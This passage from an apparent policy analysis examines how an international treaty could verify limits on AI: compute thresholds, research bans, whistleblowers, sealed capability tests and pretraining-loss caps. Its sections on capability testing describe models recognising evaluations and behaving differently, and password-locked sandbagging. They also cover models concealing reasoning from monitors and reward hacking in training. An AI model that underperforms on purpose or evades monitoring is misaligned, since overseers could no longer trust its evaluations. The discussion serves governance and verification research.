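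A treaty could restore the margin lost to software gains by lowering the computing limit on a schedule, for example to a third of its previous level each year, without further talks. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan for a joint international AI laboratory, called for lowering the limit over time to offset algorithmic progress.

A schedule has to assume a rate, though. Parties who think g is between 2 and 10 might compromise on about 4.5, which gives a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years. This limit is five times stricter than necessary if efficiency doubles each year, and five times too loose if it grows tenfold each year. Making the limit another five times stricter would cover tenfold growth for those two years, but the limit would then be 25 times stricter than necessary if efficiency only doubles each year.

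Schedules and margins do answer the fifth premise when progress is steady. If efficiency triples every year, the parties have time to notice that the agreement is weakening, and they can make reductions they have already agreed to without negotiating again.

Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. If a comparable method appeared the day after a scheduled cut, the limit would immediately be 7.2 times too high. A hundredfold margin could cover the jump, but it would shrink to 14-fold and, at the threefold rate, run out after 2.4 years instead of 4.2.

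The draft treaty has an emergency procedure for such cases that lets the head of its technical body change the limit immediately if delay would endanger security. After thirty days the change needs approval from an executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China, each with a veto. This would speed up the response but would not help with detection. A state that finds a much better method in secret has no reason to report it, and it could veto a lower limit if its rival became suspicious.

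Drift can also speed up. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. The definition requires AI to have made capabilities progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report on Anthropic, reads that report as showing that the company has already met the definition. If efficiency growth also doubled its pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. A schedule of limits based on the old rate would be three times too loose after one year and nine times too loose after two.

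### Capping total computation

A limit could also apply to all the computation used to improve AI, including experiments, instead of to the size of single runs. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this for AI companies. Each company would disclose how it uses its computing power, and an independent auditor would check the disclosure. In their sample disclosure, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. They suggest capping that share at 15%, with the rest going to customers, safety research and other uses.

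They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in AI progress) by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent disaster and would use it to set up something more durable.

This kind of cap has an advantage over a limit on single runs because it slows the growth of A, which gives the parties more time to inspect and respond. It doesn't hold capability at a fixed level, since the permitted research still produces better methods, which developers can apply to every chip they have.

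A cap on research also needs more intrusive inspection than a limit on single runs, because inspectors need to know each job's purpose as well as its size. For example, they need to know whether a model is writing code for a customer or to improve its successor. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on research inputs depend on such accounts of how computing power is used, because a developer could otherwise move the prohibited work to computers that nobody monitors effectively. Even small gaps would matter, because if inspectors cannot explain 0.1% of the work on a million chips, the equivalent of 1,000 chips is left for experiments.

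A simpler version would freeze the number of chips in each state. Inspectors could verify the freeze by counting chips, and it would limit how many copies of a model a state could run. But the same chips would become more productive each year as A rose.

### Models that already exist

A limit on new training runs does not cover a model that a state trained lawfully before signing the agreement. That model may already be close to the threshold and need only a little post-training to cross it.

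Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by treating any further training of an existing model as post-training and capping it at 10²³ FLOP. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many had published the weights, so a treaty could not stop people from using those models, but it could try to prevent large modifications.

The cap is low for pretraining but high for some other methods. It equals the computation used by about 160 distillation runs of the size described earlier. The draft applies the cap to each run separately, so the parties would also have to decide whether to count successive runs on the same model together. The cap also doesn't cover changes that leave the weights alone, such as better prompts, tools or more computation per answer.

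Lowering the limit comes too late once someone has trained a dangerous model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett points out that the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training leaves many copies on different machines, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a state has deleted them all. Since copies could remain, the parties would have to monitor inference, even on small clusters.

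### The cost of lowering the limit

A lower limit affects more people. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million in rented computing power. If cost scales in proportion, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2.6 million, and one of 10²³ FLOP about $70,000. A rule that at first covered a handful of companies would eventually cover university research groups. Computation also gets cheaper, so more people can afford a run of any given size even if the limit doesn't change.

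A lower limit would also forbid more harmless work, because algorithms don't improve equally fast for every purpose. If the parties lowered the limit because language models had become more efficient, they would also restrict a large weather model that had gained nothing from the new methods. Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but inspectors would have to check that each exempt run was what its developer said it was.

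Inspectors would have to track smaller chip clusters every year. If efficiency triples, the parties need to watch clusters a third as large to get the same assurance about capability. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues think the search may become quite difficult below 100 H100s. Lowering the limit can deal with excessive training in monitored data centres, but it does not affect a hidden cluster that efficiency gains have made large enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett expects computation-based controls to become infeasible eventually, for example if one consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

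Better monitoring hardware may come too late to help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, then another 4 years to become widespread. If software efficiency tripled each year, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP after 5.5 years, or 1.5 × 10²² FLOP after 8 years, to hold capability at the same level. The lower limit is slightly more than one H100 performs in a year.

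Rival states would also have to negotiate any change to the threshold. The European Commission can revise the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament, but no equivalent authority could do this for two rival powers. Even experts who want similar institutions disagree about where to set the initial limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes two plans that would reserve the largest training runs for a joint laboratory, one with a limit of 10²³ FLOP and the other with a limit of 10²⁴.

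The efficiency gain A would also differ between rival states. If the limit is 10²⁵ and efficiency has risen tenfold in one state and threefold in the other, the first can reach 10²⁶ in effective compute and the second only 3 × 10²⁵. A limit low enough to restrain the leader restricts the other state more than necessary. The leader would have to reveal how good its methods are to show why the limit should fall, but it benefits from keeping that secret and from keeping the higher limit.

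### How a compute limit compares with nuclear inspection

The table applies the four tests of verification to nuclear material accounting and to a compute limit that stands in for a capability threshold.

| Test | Nuclear material accounting | Compute limit |
|---|---|---|
| What do inspectors observe? | Kilograms of plutonium and uranium | Chips and the work they do |
| How strongly does it bear on the forbidden thing? | Strongly at declared sites, because a bomb needs a known amount of material | Strongly on the size of a training run, but less and less on capability |
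| Is detection timely? | Inspectors can plan visits around known conversion times | Possibly for a large run, but not for a new method used in a permitted one |
| What secrets does it expose? | Mainly those of nuclear sites | Few from counting chips, but many from measuring efficiency |

Daley argues that verification problems in AI make one another worse. Giving states more assurance of compliance exposes more secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves more doubt. Domestic opponents of an agreement can then use that doubt to demand still more assurance. If the parties had to revise the limit every year, they might have this dispute each time.

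## Restricting the research that produces algorithmic gains

States could also restrict research that improves algorithms. Scher and colleagues proposed this in November 2025, in the draft treaty whose compute limits appeared in the last section. They dislike the idea of banning research but consider it unavoidable, because algorithms can keep improving under a compute limit. They also fear that somebody will find a quite different approach to AI that needs far less computing power, which a limit on the size of training runs would not prevent.

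### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which advance would bring such a system within reach, so the draft restricts five broad kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capability of general-purpose AI, or dramatically cut the computation it needs
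- ways of spreading training over many sites so that it escapes monitoring
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- better designs for AI chips.

The restrictions would cover research on more efficient chips, partly because these chips use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate models, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. Officials would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which may continue under monitoring, and "banned" work, which nobody may carry out, fund, teach or publish.

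The list includes only training methods, although the drafters say in their commentary that the ban must also cover inference. Negotiators would have to resolve this discrepancy, because better tools and longer reasoning can raise a model's capability without further training.

The draft connects the research ban to its compute limits through a list of approved techniques.

| Size of training run | Rule |
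|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions |

An inspector who finds an unlisted method in the code has evidence that someone did restricted research. The list also reduces the worry that inspection will expose secrets, since code that contains only techniques known to both sides reveals little. But a state that wanted to use its own best methods in these runs would first have to disclose them.

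A technical body would interpret and revise these categories. Every party would send a representative to its research division. The body's head could change the boundaries of restricted research immediately under the thirty-day emergency procedure described earlier.

The United States and China must both agree before inspectors can make a "challenge inspection", a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host then has 24 hours to let them in, and no state has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. The need for both to agree is a serious weakness, because either power could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the convention's council vote to stop it.

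### Looking for research instead of chips

A new training method may fit in a few pages of code, and a researcher can remember the idea. Testing it may also take little hardware. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s, and the draft lets anyone keep up to 16 outside monitored sites. The experiments behind the transformer used less than a hundredth of the 10²² FLOP at which oversight begins. Inspectors who watched only chips and training runs would therefore miss much of the research they were trying to stop, so they also need evidence from people and records.

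Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people can do the work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked in restricted fields and keep track of where they live and work. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Monitoring everyone who attends the top AI conferences would mean tracking about 70,000 people, and millions have at least a basic technical knowledge of AI.

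Publication patterns can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Under a research ban this clue would lose most of its value, because researchers in every state that complied would stop publishing too. A more suspicious sign would be forty specialists in training methods leaving their universities within a few months, with none appearing at another known employer.

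Records of experiments could provide more direct evidence. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies log every computing job, including the chip-hours it used, who ran it, and which model and data it involved. An auditor could compare the log with what staff say they were working on. But the log would cover only declared computers, and a state could falsify it.

### Will people talk?

Three of the six verification layers in the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. All three depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. Whistleblower programmes would show employees some of what their employer had told inspectors, so that they could spot a lie, and might offer them anonymity and money. Interviewers would keep to an agreed list of questions to protect other secrets. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations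 from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own inspectors.

The number of people involved makes a large difference. Suppose that everyone who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If a violation involved that many people, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99²⁸⁷ ≈ 94%.

With 20 people, the chance of detection would be only 18%. If fear reduced each person's chance of reporting to 0.1%, even 287 people would give only a 25% chance of detection. The real figures could be lower, because a government that plans to cheat will choose people it trusts and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say the reliability of all three layers is unclear.

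For the whistleblower programme to work under an authoritarian government, that government would have to let its scientists meet foreign inspectors regularly and in person, which Baker and colleagues suggest as a defence against suppression. Enough scientists would also have to believe that the channel was safe, even though the state may control their careers, their passports and their relatives' jobs.

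Scher and colleagues go further in protecting informants. Their draft treats retaliation as a treaty violation, cancels confidentiality agreements that would prevent a report, and promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They say nuclear safeguards contain no such protections. But the draft also allows a researcher's home state to supervise interviews "to ensure no misconduct", and few people would admit to a secret project in front of their own government. Asylum may also come too late for relatives still in the country. The system would probably work better against the United States than against China, so China would get more assurance from the same rules.

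### Limiting the share of computation spent on research

A softer approach lets research continue but with fewer chips. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, published a set of proposals called *How to pace the US frontier*. The main option would require each American AI company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

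The two kinds of research are hard to tell apart, since most projects involve some of both. The group would therefore make companies publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that slipped capabilities research into that share would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the benefit. Companies also could not train on customers' data or buy AI-generated data from outside, because a friendly "customer" could otherwise produce training material and sell it back.

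Auditors with extensive access would check the accounts, though the group thinks interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough if penalties were harsh. Larsen and Dean, whose later version caps capabilities research directly, are less trusting. They argue that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logging, but that further measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computing power, a firm with a 15% cap could be using 21%, or two-fifths more than its allowance. That might be tolerable for a policy meant to slow progress, but it is too much for a ban, because a small part of that 6% would be enough to test many new algorithms.

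AI Futures Project would keep broadly the same rules for an agreement between the United States and China, but expects several things to change:

- A deal could buy years or even decades, compared with about one year if the United States acted alone.
- Auditors would need more access, and the two governments would have to agree on who they were.
- Governments can tamper with hardware in ways that companies probably would not, so inspectors would need stronger equipment, such as network taps.
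- If the parties had not prepared such equipment, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time.

The group also finds it more attractive to publish all AI research under an international deal. Inspectors would have fewer secrets to protect, and nobody would gain a private advantage from a discovery. But publication would also give every state the methods for crossing a capability threshold.

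The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests that companies move resources from automated AI research to safety or to serving users only after that research passes a set level of risk. Companies would give up nothing at first, but someone would have to test whether the research had passed that level.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei's essay of November 2026 proposes restricting who or what does the research. AI companies have long used models for routine parts of the work, such as writing code that filters data, but he wants to prevent models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding. To limit the speed of development, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve future frontier models,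 and a government agency could extend the wait. But he rejects a pause in development, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the period could grow over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer wholly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI needs six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

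Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement in a model. If a company had to wait only after a "significantly" better model, it could release many small upgrades instead.

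A waiting period also depends on the accounts of computing power that Lifland recommends, even though it doesn't limit computing power. Without those accounts, a state could copy the model to an unmonitored cluster on the day training ended and use it there.

A research cap slows progress immediately, but a waiting period has little effect while models contribute little to research, and a larger one as they take over the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a LessWrong post, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A California bill of December 2026 would combine them from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

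### When AI does the research

As AI takes over research, verification that relies on people gets weaker. Fewer employees will know what a project is for, and a state will no longer need hundreds of rare specialists to make progress. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and data centre technicians, but a technician may not know what the chips are computing. They mention possibly requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

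Automated research also leaves new evidence, because AI agents receive instructions, call tools and write code through software that can record every step, whereas human researchers can talk without leaving a record. Inspectors might have an AI read these records and report only whether it found a violation, and then erase its memory. AI Futures Project considers AI auditors especially useful for this reason. But the inspected state would own the logs and would have to show that they were complete.

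*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that AI systems that do research also need chips to run. More computing power means more of these AI researchers and more experiments at once. That should make a large automated laboratory easier to find than a human one, but a small one could still escape notice. An agent that runs on a model with 100 billion weights and writes 50 tokens a second needs about 10¹³ FLOP per second. At 40% of their rated speed, 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, could run 640 such agents. At a quarter of that efficiency, they could still run 160. The agents would need more chips for their experiments, and the best models may be much larger than this one.

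In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. They warned that once models could do so, a treaty would also have to control inference, with more invasive inspections. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI now speeds up research considerably, so a ban would have to cover research done by existing models as well as by people.

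### Objections to restricting research

Scientists may object that governments should not forbid ideas. In the United States this is also a legal problem. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the constitutional right to free speech probably protects algorithms, though not model weights. They say that classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban on speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in nuclear weapons research. Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court ruled. A cap on computation would probably be easier to defend in court, because it restricts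 the use of machines rather than speech.

Tracking thousands of scientists would also give governments a powerful surveillance tool. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. Narrow interview questions would help, as would paying researchers to do other work, which an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. But American and Chinese officials would still question each other's best researchers under the treaty, giving both governments a very good opportunity to recruit spies.

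The boundaries of the restricted research are vague too. Someone who finds a better way to select medical texts for a diagnostic model may also have found a better way to train a general one. Under the draft, researchers could ask an office for a ruling and report accidental discoveries through a secure channel. That protects honest researchers, but inspectors would still have to decide what counts as a "significant" improvement. The softer proposals are also vague. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would involve, so supporters and opponents argue about different policies.

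Restrictions could also hold back AI safety research. Some of this research needs a lot of computation, and experiments on old, small models may reveal little about the most capable ones. The draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations, and AI Futures Project would reserve a quarter of computing power for safety. Its publication rule could lead companies to keep their newest methods out of experiments they have to publish. The group would let auditors approve exceptions and start with a safety share of 5% while it worked out the details.

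The objection most relevant to verification is that if one state stops its research and the other continues in secret, the second gains a lead that inspectors may not notice. AI Futures Project replies that the United States could stop for a while without losing its lead. It argues that China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Parrack adds that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China and could use this for research labour if it had to speed up again.

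Those replies may reassure the United States but would worry China. The larger the American reserve of chips, the faster the United States could pull ahead if it abandoned the agreement. AI Futures Project recognises that idle chips could allow very fast progress after a deal collapsed. In response, it has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side would stand to lose its chips. Each side would still keep any methods it had discovered in secret, and could use them on whatever hardware survived.

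## Testing capability directly

If states can neither hold a capability threshold with a compute limit nor reliably stop the research that raises capability, they could test the finished models. In the opening case, inspectors could have given the new model a research project and watched it succeed. A test measures what the states actually promised to limit, so inspectors would not have to guess at algorithmic efficiency. But the other side can rely on the result only if it can answer four questions:

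1. Is this the strongest model the state has?
2. Is it the model the state actually uses?
3. Did the test draw out what the model can do?
4. Can both sides trust the test without exposing the model's weights or the test questions?

### Models that never go on sale

AI companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so inspectors who test only public models can miss the most capable ones. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026, according to 机器之心. The November model scored 186.3 on AECI, Anthropic's combined capability scale, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model on sale. That 6.9-point lead is larger than the 4.7-point gain from Fable 5 to its successor, Fable 5.1.

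An agreement that sets a threshold on automated research would have to cover every model from the end of its training, because a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Inspectors who had verified the record of a training run could ask for the model it produced. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, so inspectors would need records of much smaller runs than most proposed limits cover.

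### A test on hardware that neither side can read

Suppose the state does bring its strongest model. It won't want to hand over the weights, which its rival could copy. The inspectors won't want to hand over the questions, because the state could train the model to fail them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. Some Nvidia chips already have one. A test could work like this:

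1. Both sides read the test program and approve it.
2. The state supplies its weights and the inspectors supply their questions, each encrypted with a separate key.
3. The chip confirms that it is running the approved program. Only then do the two sides release their keys to it.
4. The program puts the questions to the model, marks the answers, and outputs only what the parties agreed on, such as "below the threshold".
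5. It also outputs a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single one.

The fingerprint helps with the second question. If the machines that run the model every day produce the same code as the tested model, they hold the same weights. But developers often update their models, and even a harmless update changes the fingerprint, so the parties would have to decide which updates require a new test. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the tools and instructions around the model, which can make it much more capable.

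Like other security features in chips, this hardware may not withstand an attack by a government, and China would have particular reason to distrust a chip designed in the United States. The method also suits short questions better than long projects. To find out whether a model can automate AI research, inspectors might have to let it write code, train smaller models and revise its plans for several days. The protected environment would then have to cover many chips and tools, each of which could leak information or contain a flaw.

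Even perfect hardware would guarantee only that a particular program tested a particular file. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluation science is still at an early stage, so many important properties may remain impossible to verify even after engineers solve the security problems.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Testing can confirm that a model has a capability but can't rule one out, because a model that fails a task might succeed with more attempts or with different instructions or tools.

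A test can miss an ability by chance. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 300 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so inspectors who see 300 failures cannot confidently rule out a 1% success rate. At that success rate, a state that later makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. One success may be enough for some purposes, such as finding a better training algorithm.

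A better set-up can also raise the success rate. "Elicitation" means drawing out a model's abilities with better prompts, tools and supporting software. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three benchmarks. It treats the low forecast as conservative because nobody has optimised that set-up or given the model extra computation.

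Further training can add more. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on AECI with nearly the same pretraining loss. Inspectors who cleared a model at GPT-4o's level could not assume that its successors would stay near that level just because pretraining had not improved. The parties could set the permitted score well below the one they fear, but they would have to guess how much later work might add.

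Some tests also lack questions hard enough to measure the most capable models. METR could say only that the longest task Claude Mythos Preview could complete was "at least" 16 hours long, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The model was near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report on public models, that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

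Inspectors also need tasks that match the threshold. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The models' results are strong evidence of one research skill, but people set the goal and the measure of success in advance. *When AI builds itself* also reports that Claude was much weaker at choosing which problems to work on. Two states could agree on both findings and still disagree about whether the model could "automate AI research".

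A state under a capability limit wants its model to score low in a treaty test, whereas a company seeking customers wants its model to score as high as possible. The state could give the model poor tools, or train it to fail certain kinds of question unless the prompt contains a password. Inspectors would need to elicit the model's full capability themselves, and ideally train it further to see whether the missing ability appears. That takes time and close access to the model, which the state has good reason to refuse.

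### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has reported that its newer models can often do this. Unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal a test. A sealed test computer with no outside connection would be especially easy to recognise.

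In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Recent models also solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than AISI expected.

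This evidence is mostly about behaviour. A model that suspects a test may avoid cheating or breaking rules, but that doesn't mean it will pretend to be bad at mathematics. The greater danger for capability tests is that a state could exploit this awareness by training its model to do poorly whenever the situation looks like an inspection. The deception would be more precise if the model recognised inspections reliably. Inspectors have been able to look for such tricks in the model's written reasoning, but that will work less well if the model no longer needs to write its reasoning down.

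### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

Another option is to measure how well the model predicts text, instead of asking it to perform dangerous tasks. Pachocki (November 2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers use pretraining loss as a shared measure. The developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

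Pretraining loss reflects improvements that a compute count misses. A common approximation is

L = L₀ + k / Eᵃ

Here L is loss, E is effective compute, and k and a are constants that researchers fit to data. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computation, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Suppose that L₀ is 0.5, a is 0.05, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP gives a loss of 0.80. If effective compute rises tenfold, the part of the loss above L₀ falls from 0.30 to about 0.27, and total loss falls to about 0.77. This is true whether the developer used ten times as many chip-hours or found an algorithm ten times as efficient. In the opening case, chip inspectors would have noticed nothing, but measuring the loss would have shown that the new training method worked, provided it improved pretraining.

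Loss fell from 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview to 0.237 for the later Claude Fable 5.2, although most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心 notes that California's and New York's AI safety laws also set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Since June, Anthropic has called for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computation alone, because so much of the acceleration in AI research comes from efficiency.

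Pachocki's proposal has other attractions. Loss summarises a wide range of abilities in one number, and it doesn't level off as quickly as most test scores do. Developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could take effect while the model is still relatively weak. Measuring loss may also give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Companies' figures are hard to compare, loss is hard to relate to tests that could guide decisions, it misses progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. The floor affects where to set a limit. In the example above, the fall from 0.80 to 0.77 removes about a tenth of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.5, but nearly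 a third if it is 0.7. Larsen and colleagues would welcome a temporary ban on models with lower loss, but think other ways of slowing AI would be better.

### Anthropic's reply

On 4 December Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit (details in 机器之心).

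Loss doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and an AECI score of 137, while o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

A developer can also make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. It could change how training winds down, add a second training goal, or use a method that doesn't predict the next token. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point by saying that one could surely build a very capable model without the letter "Z". Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If 1% of the tokens in a test contain a "z" and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a million, each contributes 13.8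 instead of less than one, which raises the average by about 0.13. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss would go from 0.761 to about 0.89, close to GPT-4o's, although the model would be just as good at most work. Inspectors would easily notice a missing letter, but they might not notice a subtler gap in the training data.

Kaplan argues that combined capability scores are harder to falsify, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie to its auditors. That is a good argument about companies that sell their models, but the commercial penalty would not deter a government with a secret research model, because it has no customers to lose.

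The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to cheat. Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that went through the same round of post-training. Their scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, where lower is better. He calls this evidence preliminary, and the largest model was also the most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. Models with lower loss can also do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. This supports OpenAI's side, as Kaplan acknowledges, but he expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

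Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, highlights another of Anthropic's points, that developers could spend the period under a limit finding better ways to train. Loss would stay flat while developers accumulated the methods for a sudden improvement, much as gw thinks happened at OpenAI before 2026. Neither a loss limit nor a capability test restricts research that a developer hasn't yet used in a model.

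Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures:

- general capability after all training
- the ability to evade monitoring
- how much AI speeds up AI research, and how far humans remain involved.

Anthropic had already published figures of the last kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. A state would find it harder to manipulate all of these consistently than just one. But the parties would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflict, and most of them require access to a developer's internal records.

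### Could two states compare their losses?

OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of 0.904 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a loss of 0.279, but the companies measured them on different text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two models' loss curves are comparable.

O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that a model's loss per token also depends on how it divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one divides the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, but their loss per character is 0.2 in both cases.

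A shared test set, scored per character, would remove both differences but would still favour models trained on similar text. If most of the set were in English, a Chinese model trained mainly on Chinese could have a higher loss than an equally capable American one, and so could get closer to the treaty limit than its score suggested. The parties could include equal amounts of text in each language, but they would also have to agree on the mix of code, science and everyday writing.

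A shared test set would not prevent deliberate underperformance either. A state that knew the test text could train its model to predict it badly and so appear to comply with a loss limit, whereas the usual worry in testing is that developers train on the questions to raise their scores. The set would have to stay secret, so the parties would again need the secure hardware. They still could not tell which loss corresponds to a dangerous ability or detect progress from reinforcement learning.

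Mowshowitz thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because the change in loss from one model to the next within the same company matters most at first. Two states could apply that idea by each promising not to improve on its own baseline by more than an agreed amount. This would avoid the problem of different units, but a state that started far behind would be unlikely to accept the same limit as the other.

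### Evaluators who work inside the company

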